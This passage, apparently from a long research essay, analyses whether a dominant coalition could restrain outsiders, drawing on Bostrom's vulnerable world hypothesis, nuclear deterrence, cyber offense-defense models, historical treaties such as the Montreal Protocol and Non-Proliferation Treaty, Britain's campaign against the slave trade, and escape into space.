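Bostrom doubts that anyone could have kept the secret for long. A government could close its physics departments, but the students it sent home would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently, and no one could collect all the glass in the world. In Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, people abandon many cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for anyone who has the forbidden materials.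 In the pessimistic version, society breaks down into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes, no reliable mechanism solves the most serious global coordination problems, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

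If people can cause mass destruction with few resources, a large margin of power is not enough to stop them, because the margin only measures how many resources the coalition has. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a population of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If a coalition polices 99% of humanity perfectly but not the other 1%, about 80 of them remain free to act.

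Whether 80 is too many depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two technologies that would each take a team of five semi-skilled people a year to use. One produces a single bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons, and most cities would probably survive its invention. The other produces a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. Civilization would probably last no more than a few years after that invention, because a single successful team could destroy it.

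Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent malicious use of such a pathogen, even if it refused surveillance out of respect for privacy. But he doesn't require that state's agreement. One superpower dominant enough to impose controls on the rest of the world in an emergency would be sufficient to address this danger. The coalition would therefore need to cover every jurisdiction, and it could use dominance to do so.

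The coalition would have the most difficulty if destruction were easy to cause and territory were easy to defend. A state that nobody could invade might refuse inspections, and any of its citizens might build a weapon, such as a disease, that its neighbors' territorial defenses would not stop. The advice to ignore one's competitors would be disastrous in this situation.

### How closely the coalition would have to watch

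Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what each wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Finnveden and his co-authors estimate that one constant watcher would cost $88,000 a year, more than 600 times as much, mainly because their software would have roughly the computing power of a human brain, while Bostrom's only has to recognize suspicious activity. The cheaper system might be able to spot someone assembling a bomb, but it would be poor at judging whether a group of programmers was building a forbidden AI system.

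Less drastic measures could help with some threats. For example, laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of making it themselves, but that works only if the dangerous ingredients are scarce. Changing people's motives would do little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the new weapon will be. If one person is enough to ruin civilization, 4,000 willing people are about as dangerous as 8,000.

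Protective technology might eventually make surveillance unnecessary. Easily made bombs, for example, would stop being a danger if people could cheaply keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective inventions relative to dangerous ones. But he thinks some destructive technologies may have no affordable defense, even once technology is fully developed.

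Because the warning might come only hours or days before an attack, a coalition might have to build the monitoring system in advance and leave most of it switched off. That undermines the case for leaving outsiders alone until they become a threat. Bostrom concedes that even a system on standby would make oppression more likely, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

Many harmful practices do not require anything like this. Bostrom also considers a version of global warming much worse than the real one, in which vast numbers of people each do a little damage. Authorities can penalize polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape. The problem is how many people have a reason to pollute. Bostrom thinks a personal saving of less than 1% of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population.

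Competitive selection usually causes damage in this gradual way. But a polluter who escapes punishment usually remains one polluter, while a firm that replaces its staff with unconscious machines may outgrow its rivals and become a large part of the economy. A coalition could tolerate a few such firms only if it tracked how fast they were growing.

### Where retaliation is certain

A country has assured retaliation if it can absorb its enemies' worst possible attack and still do them unacceptable harm. Bostrom writes that many nuclear strategists think the United States and the Soviet Union had both reached this point by the mid-1960s. Until then, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis.

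Submarines helped the most, because an attacker had little hope of finding and destroying them all at once. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock also helped, but it was very expensive and made accidents more likely. A large force of missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack, but it could also threaten the other side's missiles and so make a crisis more dangerous. In 1985, the Soviet Union added launchers that could move by road.

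A weak outsider can use the same protection, as North Korea does against its much richer neighbor. Even if it would lose a war, it can deter an attack by threatening losses greater than what the coalition would gain. The coalition can bargain with the outsider, pay it to cooperate or tolerate it, but can't conquer it without unacceptable losses. The protected outsider might then grow by using the practices the coalition wants to stop.

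The outsider's nuclear threat does not deter everything, however. A government's threat to use nuclear weapons may be credible if it faces conquest, but it is much less credible that the government would invite its own destruction because the coalition had stopped selling it computer chips. The coalition can therefore still deny the outsider a lot without going to war, although neither side knows exactly how far it can go.

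Could the coalition simply buy enough missile defenses? Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a formula for a warship under missile attack that gives a rough idea. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, shared equally among them, the expected number of hits is

Q·A·(1 − P)^(D/A),

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. In retaliation, the outsider fires the missiles and the coalition tries to stop them. If P is 90% and every missile that gets through hits, the expected hits are as follows:

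| Interceptors per missile | Outsider fires 100 missiles | Outsider fires 1,000 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 |

If both sides build ten times as much, ten times as many missiles get through. Unlike the army in the invasion model, the defender probably can't fill every gap, because interceptors would start to interfere with each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect this contest to keep favoring the attacker.

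A richer coalition can still improve its chances by buying more interceptors per missile. With three for each of 100 missiles, it would have about a 90% chance of stopping them all. But the remaining 10% chance of losing at least one city might be enough to deter it. The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. If one decoy could fool all of them, buying more would not help.

### Whether AI could weaken retaliation

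Pimpale examines how an actor with much better AI might escape this kind of deterrence. Retaliation depends on three things, and defeating any one of them would be enough:

- The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order it. An attacker might kill them all at the start, or face a leader whom everyone knows to be a pacifist.
- Enough weapons must survive. An attacker that could disable every land-based missile and every missile submarine at once would have nothing to fear from them.
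- The response must hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. Missile defenses or shelters for the whole population could prevent that, and some dictators and terrorists may not care what happens to their people.

These are targets for AI to aim at, and Pimpale doesn't claim that AI can already hit any of them. He lists several reasons for doubt. Building a new weapon may take slow and expensive physical experiments as well as intelligence. The weapon may not work properly when first used outside a test, and armed forces may find it hard to integrate. A victim that loses nearly all its missiles may still be able to launch a few. He also expects AI systems built with present methods to take months or years to become vastly more capable than people, so several rival projects could be improving at the same time.

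An ability to disarm others could be dangerous even before it was complete. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which both sides could easily track submarines but could hardly detect missile launches. Whichever side struck first would have destroyed the other and survived almost unharmed, or at least might have believed it would. Each would have had a strong reason to strike first, even if neither wanted a war. A coalition that was visibly getting better at finding an outsider's missiles could put that outsider in the same position. The coalition would have to reassure the outsider or move very fast, and moving fast would mean relying on a weapon that no one had used in war.

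### Whether AI favors cyber attackers

Attackers could defeat a coalition that depends on computers through cyberattacks as well as conquest. They particularly value zero days, software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for these flaws shows how better tools could help either attackers or defenders.

Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some at random. The defender fixes those it finds, so the attacker can use only the ones the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to end up with

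A·(N − D)/N

zero days. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker gets about 9. If each finds 50, it gets 25. If each finds 90, it gets 9 again, and if both find all 100, it gets none. So an equal improvement in both sides' tools helps the attacker until the defender is finding half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

The model can also show how much effort an attacker needs to expect one usable flaw. The table measures effort by how many of the 100 flaws the attacker finds.

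| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws the attacker must find | Defender's effort compared with attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 25 to 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 98 | 50 | 2 to 1 |
| 99 | 100 | 1 to 1 |

A coalition that finds half of the flaws in its software can work 25 times as hard as an attacker and still expect a break-in. Once it finds 99 of them, an attacker needs to work as hard as the coalition does to break in. The coalition therefore needs to find nearly all of its flaws, even if it has a large lead over the attacker. This is especially important for the dominant institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe, because it would run its army and economy on software.

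Programmers constantly add new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones appear. But attackers and defenders with similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defenders. For these reasons, Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They expected defense to win decisively if tools eventually let defenders find the great majority of flaws and stay ahead of new ones. When they wrote in 2019, human testers were still finding flaws that automated tools missed. AI tools have improved considerably since then, which moves both sides along the curve. It is hard to tell how far along they are because the total number of flaws in a large system is unknown.

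### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Critics have long doubted that the offense-defense balance is usable, complaining that scholars have no agreed definition of it and that nobody can measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond to both complaints. They define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This is more precise than calling attack "easy", but it covers only taking territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that the ratio will vary with how much the defender spends, so even a careful measurement may not hold after an arms race.

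Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether any meaningful balance of technology, geography and human factors substantially affects how likely or severe wars are. He also describes a disagreement over whether states can learn about each other's intentions from their choice of forces. Defensive realists, who think states mainly seek security, think they may be able to, while offensive realists, who expect states to seek power whenever they can, disagree. This matters to a coalition because, if defensive realists are right, it could leave alone an outsider with purely defensive weapons and save its strength for others.

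In 1914, European powers failed to foresee years of trench warfare, and many scholars blame their failure to notice how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense. These governments had professional general staffs and strong reasons to judge the balance correctly. A coalition trying to judge weapons that don't exist yet will probably do worse.

A coalition that overestimates the strength of defense may let outsiders grow until they can conquer it. If it underestimates defense, it may start a war it can't win, or spend heavily to control neighbors who could never have hurt it. Because it could err either way, it should probably prefer measures that work under several possible balances, such as pooling defenses and monitoring the few technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

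### How likely it is that all three conditions fail

Assadi thinks it unclear whether the ultimate balance of technology will favor defense. That doubt enters his lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, the product of the chances that there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage. If each is 0.7, a number chosen purely for illustration, the bound is

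0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

So someone with these beliefs should put the probability of an evolutionary future at no less than a third. If there is also a 10% chance of extinction or an AI takeover beforehand, that minimum falls to about 31%.

The last two probabilities have to be conditional, and this can change the result. Strong defenses make it harder to conquer the world, so a world without a world government is more likely than average to have strong defenses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that defense will be strong, and the chance of a world government is 10% if defense is strong and 40% if it is weak. The chance of no world government is then 0.69, close to the 0.7 above. But given that there is none, the chance that defense is weak is about 0.61, not 0.7. If coordination is equally likely either way, the bound is 0.29 instead of 0.34.

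On the other hand, the bound assumes that strong defense could prevent an evolutionary future entirely. If defense protects only each group's own territory and competition decides what happens to everything else, the true probability could be much higher than the product.

Assadi argues that to be confident humanity will choose its future, someone must be confident that at least one of the conditions holds. To lower the bound to 5%, they would have to be 95% sure of one condition, or give each of the three about a 63% chance of holding if the ones before it fail.

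## What past coalitions did about those who stayed outside

Of the three conditions Assadi names, governments have the most practice with coordination. They have agreed to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear weapons and the slave trade, and each time some important countries stayed out at first.

### The smallest group worth joining

In 1969 most professional ice hockey players went without helmets. Many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, but one told *Newsweek* that they would all wear helmets if the league required it, and nobody would mind. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, opens with this story, then studies cases in which each person does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

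He uses k for the smallest number of people who would gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else did. If k is the whole population, only a universal agreement is worth signing. If k is smaller, a partial coalition can benefit its members, though those who stay out benefit more.

Suppose a harbor clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once, and 100 owners have one ship each. If 90 of them agree to sail only a third of the time, 30 of their ships are out at any moment. Even if the other ten owners always sail, the total is 40, so the scheme works. With 120 owners, all of them have to join, because a single refusal would push the total above 40.

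Schelling gives whaling as another case where the number of outsiders matters more than the number of members. If enough people hunt without limit, no group of whalers can gain by restraining itself, however large the group. Schelling assumes fixed populations, but under competitive selection the outsiders multiply. In the harbor with 100 owners, the coalition of 90 fails as soon as the outsiders add an eleventh ship, even if no member has left.

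He also points out that a coalition can be too large. Once it is well above k, the people outside may benefit so much that they have no reason to form a restrained group of their own. Whalers are more tempted to stay out as the coalition grows, because more whales are left to catch. When people share the cost of a lighthouse, by contrast, each new member makes joining cheaper for the next.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

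No world police force makes countries keep their treaties, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members would rather stay in than leave. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models to show that when many countries shared a resource, such treaties achieved little more than the countries would have achieved without cooperating.

A simplified example, not Barrett's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 countries share a sea. Cleaning up costs a country $10 million and brings every country, including itself, $3 million in benefits. If four countries do it, each gets $12 million in benefits for its $10 million, so k is 4. The other 96 get $12 million without paying anything. A fifth country would net only $5 million by joining, so it stays out. None of the four leaves, because the remaining three would lose money by continuing,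 so they would stop. The treaty is stable, but each country gains at most $12 million, whereas full cooperation would give each $290 million.

If the benefit is only $110,000 per country, a treaty needs 91 members to be worthwhile. Nearly every country joins, but each member gains $10,000, and even full cooperation would be worth only $1 million to each. Membership is therefore high when there is little to gain from the treaty.

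Countries can also get everyone to join a treaty by requiring very little of members. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, describes a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties. In a shallow treaty, every country is a member but still does too little, so universal membership is weak evidence that a coalition restrains anyone.

Punishment could discourage countries from staying outside, but it usually hurts the countries that impose it too. They can therefore threaten small penalties more credibly than large ones, but they need large ones when refusing to cooperate is very profitable. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

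### A code that rewards its followers

In the example of the sea, outsiders enjoy the clean water without contributing. Outsiders to the self-enforcing moral code that Bostrom counts among his possible singletons would miss out on its benefits, because its followers would give preferential treatment to one another. If enough agents accept the code and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, the rest may find it in their interest to adopt it too. The code could then spread to everyone without conquest.

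Suppose following a code costs 2% of an agent's income, and preferential treatment from everyone else would be worth 10%. If the benefit rises in proportion to the number of followers, joining raises an agent's income once a fifth of the population follows the code. Below a fifth, followers lose by continuing and the code dies out. If outsiders give each other equally good treatment, the threshold rises to 60%.

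So the founders need another way to reach the threshold, and they need something that outsiders want. They also have to turn down profitable deals with outsiders, which may be difficult while outsiders are still the majority.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the closest real example of such a code. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Two dozen countries signed the treaty in September 1987, but China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators, did not. A country that stayed outside could keep using cheap CFCs, and perhaps take over production that members had given up, while benefiting from the members' protection of the ozone layer.

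Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty could take effect on January 1, 1989 only if at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption. This assured early members that they would not be restraining themselves almost alone. The threshold worked like a legal version of Schelling's k, although the negotiators set it by bargaining.

Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year. The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members. The text in the FCDO (1990) treaty series defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so every ton they sold to a non-member counted against their own allowance. Non-members that met the treaty's limits could get an exemption from the trade rules.

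Barrett thinks the threat to restrict trade was credible mainly because members worried that production would move abroad. Without trade limits, that shift would have partly wasted their own sacrifices and let outsiders grow at their expense, so members had a reason to carry out the threat. Members also threatened to restrict trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but never needed to do so.

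Poor countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to help pay their costs. It started at $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In Barrett's view, the payments also made the threat of sanctions fairer, since some countries had little to gain from protecting the ozone layer. Later, when Russia threatened not to comply, the other members persuaded it to do so by hinting at trade restrictions.

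The Montreal Protocol went from partial to full coverage in about 20 years, and by September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. The original treaty only required members to halve their CFC consumption in stages, but later amendments required them to phase it out. Even then, not everyone complied. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

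A coalition with a broader aim would find these trade sanctions hard to copy. CFCs went into a limited range of products, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so similar sanctions in a climate treaty might have to cover nearly all trade, and nobody can work out the emissions behind every traded good. Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to matter may lack credibility and legitimacy. A ban on replacing workers with unconscious machines would probably face the same problem, because such machines could help make almost everything.

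### The Baruch Plan and the American nuclear monopoly

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

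The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further. It was worthless without the country most likely to build a bomb next, so the Soviet Union could block it by staying out, as any serious competitor can when a plan needs everyone.

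The United States could have tried to impose its terms. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic weapons, and Pimpale recounts that several senior American officers argued for a preventive war. The idea of a preventive war never got beyond a planning exercise. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

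One reason was reluctance to kill on that scale. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, as saying that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The nuclear monopoly also did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. According to declassified figures, the country had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe.

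American officials also misjudged how long they had before the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. In 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date, about four years too late. A coalition that plans to intervene when an outsider reaches some limit could easily make the same mistake, especially if the outsider hides its progress.

The United States kept its nuclear advantage after the first Soviet test. According to Pimpale, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s through the mid-1950s. It could have acted for several years before the Soviet Union was able to retaliate on a large scale, but it chose not to. If this advantage amounted to dominance, it is the clearest historical case of dominance being lost because it was not used.

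### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the next attempt, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the rules were no longer equal. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the others could get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries, so it could take effect without France and China, which joined only in 1992.

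Nearly every other country has joined too, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did. India tested a device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998, and Pakistan tested its own within weeks of the 1998 tests. Israel has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, but experts generally believe it built its first in the late 1960s. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. These countries gained the ability to deter much stronger enemies, which no trade concession could easily match.

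Great powers had the most success with countries that relied on them for protection. In the 1970s, the United States pressured South Korea into abandoning a secret nuclear weapons program and stopped Taiwan's program, which it had to stop again in 1988. Both countries needed American help against dangerous neighbors. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in the 1990s in exchange for money and security assurances. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, when its security had improved and its government was preparing to give up white minority rule.

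Pressure was less effective when the great power applying it wanted something else more. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program in 1979, then resumed it on a large scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It cut off most aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. India's 1974 test prompted the main exporters of nuclear technology to coordinate their controls. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the main restriction, which gave it many of the benefits of membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty though it had neither disarmed nor joined.

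North Korea shows how hard it can be to stop a member that leaves. Inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium in 1992, so the other members had about a decade's warning before it left. In 1994 the American government considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon but negotiated instead because it feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Attacks on other programs have had mixed results. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret effort to enrich uranium, and that effort ended only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

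In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine are known or believed to have them. It is hard to say how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed to the difference, because many members had no interest in a bomb or already had a nuclear-armed ally. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, but the few that stayed out or left include every country that has acquired and kept nuclear weapons since it took effect. Once armed, those countries were much harder to coerce.

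### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade relied far more on force against outsiders. It is also one of the few cases whose cost anyone has tried to calculate. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

When Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, Britain had much to lose. Its ships had carried 52% of the people transported as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. British abolitionists hoped that other countries would follow. Several agreed in principle, but their traders took over the business Britain had given up. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. By 1850,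 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

Britain had by far the strongest navy, but international law protected merchant ships from foreign searches in peacetime, so Britain had to negotiate search treaties country by country. Slave traders could avoid a search by raising the flag of a country that had not signed, often the American one. Between 1811 and 1850, slave ships carried an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic. As with whaling, restraint by some countries did little as long as others offered a way around it.

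From the mid-1830s Britain applied more force. It increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships to about 30. In 1839 Parliament authorized searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil moved to enforce its own ban.

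Britain backed down against stronger countries. It suspended its search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests, and gave way to the United States in 1841 and 1858. France ended its part in the slave trade by freeing its colonial slaves after the revolution of 1848. The United States agreed to mutual searches in 1862, during its civil war. The campaign ended when Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest.

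According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), British patrols against the slave trade captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, and at their peak they used over 14% of the British fleet. Yet they reduced the trade only modestly, and the large drop came with Brazil's 1850 law against it. Stopping ships at sea was much less effective than making a government stop the buyers on land. Britain could force Brazil to do this because Brazil was weak.

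Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in its campaign against the slave trade, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78% of national income a year for 60 years. (The items they list add up to 1.95%, apparently because lost exports to West Africa appear twice.) Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols account for only 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest is trade that Britain gave up or lost, plus higher sugar prices. The economic cost therefore came mainly from Britain obeying its own rule while others did not.

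This was a loss of income, not a reduction in Britain's growth rate. If growth had been 1.78 percentage points lower, Britain would have ended the 60 years with only about a third of the income it could have had. In fact it remained one of the richest and most powerful countries in the world, since sugar and slaves accounted for a shrinking share of countries' wealth. British leaders also showed little concern that Cuba or Brazil might catch up.

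Still, the British case counts against a strict version of the argument for universal coverage. Kaufmann and Pape point out that by realist reasoning, in which states put their relative power first, Britain should have acted only if every important power joined and bore an equal share of the cost. Britain acted even though neither condition was met. They explain its persistence mostly by domestic politics. Religious dissenters, many of whom feared that God would punish England for slavery, made up about a fifth of the electorate after 1832, and the two main parties were so evenly matched that neither could risk losing their votes. Foreign resistance may even have strengthened British resolve by making the campaign a matter of national pride, but few coalitions could count on such favorable conditions.

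The naval stations that Britain acquired in West Africa had almost no use at first beyond suppressing the slave trade, but Kaufmann and Pape note that they arguably became useful in the 1880s, when European powers were dividing up the continent. A coalition that builds the means to police outsiders may later use them for other purposes. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* objects to idealizing the campaign against the trade and concludes from it that liberals should use force sparingly.

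### From single practices to selection as a whole

Each of these coalitions opposed something specific, such as a chemical, a weapon or a trade in people. Assadi's problem is much broader, because competitors can switch to another harmful practice when a coalition bans one. This happened on a small scale with the ozone treaty, when manufacturers partly replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to control them too. A coalition that wanted to halt selection altogether would have to keep extending its rules, and each extension would give its members a new reason to leave.

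Delay also posed little danger to the coalitions in the ozone and slave trade cases. Using CFCs or importing slaves made some outsiders richer but not strong enough to overpower the members, so the members could fail for years and try again. Nuclear weapons were different because they protected the outsider that acquired them. Practices that let outsiders grow quickly would be more like nuclear weapons in this respect, and a coalition might get only one chance to stop them.

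We can't estimate a success rate from these cases either. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign because it was the most expensive they could find, and they know of only one case that clearly meets their definition of costly international moral action. The Montreal Protocol is famous because it worked. None of these efforts lasted much more than 60 years, while in the earlier growth examples, restraint often takes centuries to change who is dominant. Assadi adds that for most of history people lacked the technology to run a world government that could solve global coordination problems, so their failure to stop selection is weak evidence that better-equipped people would fail too.

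## Outsiders who leave for space, and the limits of distance

Every outsider in the historical cases shared a planet with the coalition. British warships could reach Brazil's harbors, and American aircraft could have reached North Korea's reactor. A group that leaves for another star might get beyond anyone's reach and grow there undisturbed, so a coalition that dominates Earth could lose its dominance without a military defeat.

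This is why Bostrom would not call a world government a singleton if independent colonies lay within reach of Earth, and why Finnveden and colleagues put escape among the few things a dominant institution must prevent.

### Whether a coalition could catch a runaway ship

Suppose a ship leaves Earth at half the speed of light and the coalition sends a pursuer at 0.9 of light speed ten years later, as measured by clocks on Earth. By then the ship is 5 light-years away. The pursuer gains 0.4 light-years every year, so it catches up 12.5 years after its launch, 11.25 light-years from Earth. If the pursuer were only as fast as the ship, it would never catch up.

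If the ship travels at speed u and the pursuer leaves D years later at speed v, the chase lasts uD/(v − u) years.

| Ship's speed | Pursuer's speed | Delay | Length of chase | Distance from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 100 years | 1.1 years | 1 light-year |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 years | 12.5 years | 11.25 light-years |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 years | 125 years | 112.5 light-years |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 years | 80 years | 72 light-years |
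| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 years | never ends | |

But the ship may stop before the pursuer reaches it. The nearest star is a little over 4 light-years away, so a ship at half light speed arrives after about eight and a half years, before the pursuer has left. The colony is about six years old when the pursuer gets there. If its machines double in number every year, it is more than 60 times its original size and may have launched ships of its own in several directions.

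Fast ships need a great deal of energy, which makes them easier to stop before launch. Accelerating a single ton to half light speed takes at least 1.4 × 10^19 joules, roughly 2% of the energy humanity now uses in a year, and slowing down at the destination takes additional energy. Nobody could gather that much today without attracting attention. A ship at 1% of light speed needs about 3,000 times less energy, but it takes more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, and a fast pursuer could overtake it even after leaving a century later. The pursuer would have to find it first, though, and a small ship with its engine off would be very hard to spot.

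This protection weakens as people get richer. If the world economy used a thousand times as much energy as it does now, an outsider with a tiny share of that energy would have enough to launch a fast ship. Stopping people from leaving would then be as hard as stopping them from building superior AI.

### Colonies inside the solar system

Distance gives much less protection within the solar system. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a spacecraft takes months. Empires have governed across longer delays. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* notes that before mounted couriers and telegraphs "authority moved at the speed of the human body", and that ancient Israelite communities relied on runners to carry laws and warnings. A coalition could govern Mars similarly, but its officials there would have to make urgent decisions themselves.

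International law already contains a weak rule against unauthorized departure. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space and requires them to authorize and supervise private missions. But each country supervises its own companies, and no higher authority can stop a launch that a country approves.

Governments have lately shown more interest in winning in space than in restraining one another there. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order called "Ensuring American Space Superiority". The order opens by claiming that "Superiority in space is a measure of national vision," according to Blaze Media's *Is real-life 'Star Wars' America's manifest destiny?*

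A coalition might also win or lose before anyone can leave the solar system. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that the first actor to start building a Dyson swarm, a vast cloud of solar collectors around the sun, would have a high chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, unless AGI had already settled the matter. The commenter puts this only 10 to 35 years away. Another doubts that any one actor could dominate permanently, because it is hard to send power and data between planets. A third guesses that growth on Earth alone would produce a decisive advantage first. These are only guesses, but if the third is right, controlling who leaves matters mainly for keeping a dominance that someone has already won.

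### What a race between colonists rewards

If nobody controls departure, colonists compete for empty stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what kind of colonist would win. In the model, ships land at stars, build industry there and launch more ships. Whoever lands first keeps the star, because no one can enforce a claim to an empty one. Colonists vary in their values, and each colony makes its own decisions. After enough time, the colonists at the leading edge are those who move outward at the highest average speed they can sustain.

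That speed depends on more than how fast the ships fly. If a colony grows for s years before launching, and its ships then travel x light-years at speed v, the frontier advances at

x/(s + x/v),

leaving out the time a ship needs to stop. A colony also has to replace itself. The number of new colonies it can expect to found is

G = R(s)/(C·A),

where R(s) is what it has to spend on ships after s years, C is the cost of each ship, and A is how many it must launch for one to survive the journey.

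Suppose G were 2 at the leading edge. Some colonists could then leave a little earlier or fly a little farther and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This would continue until G fell to 1, meaning that only one of each colony's ships survived to found another colony. A colony at the leading edge might spend everything on a million ships and lose all but one. Bostrom cites the model as predicting that, without a singleton, a colonization race would burn up resources that everyone could have shared.

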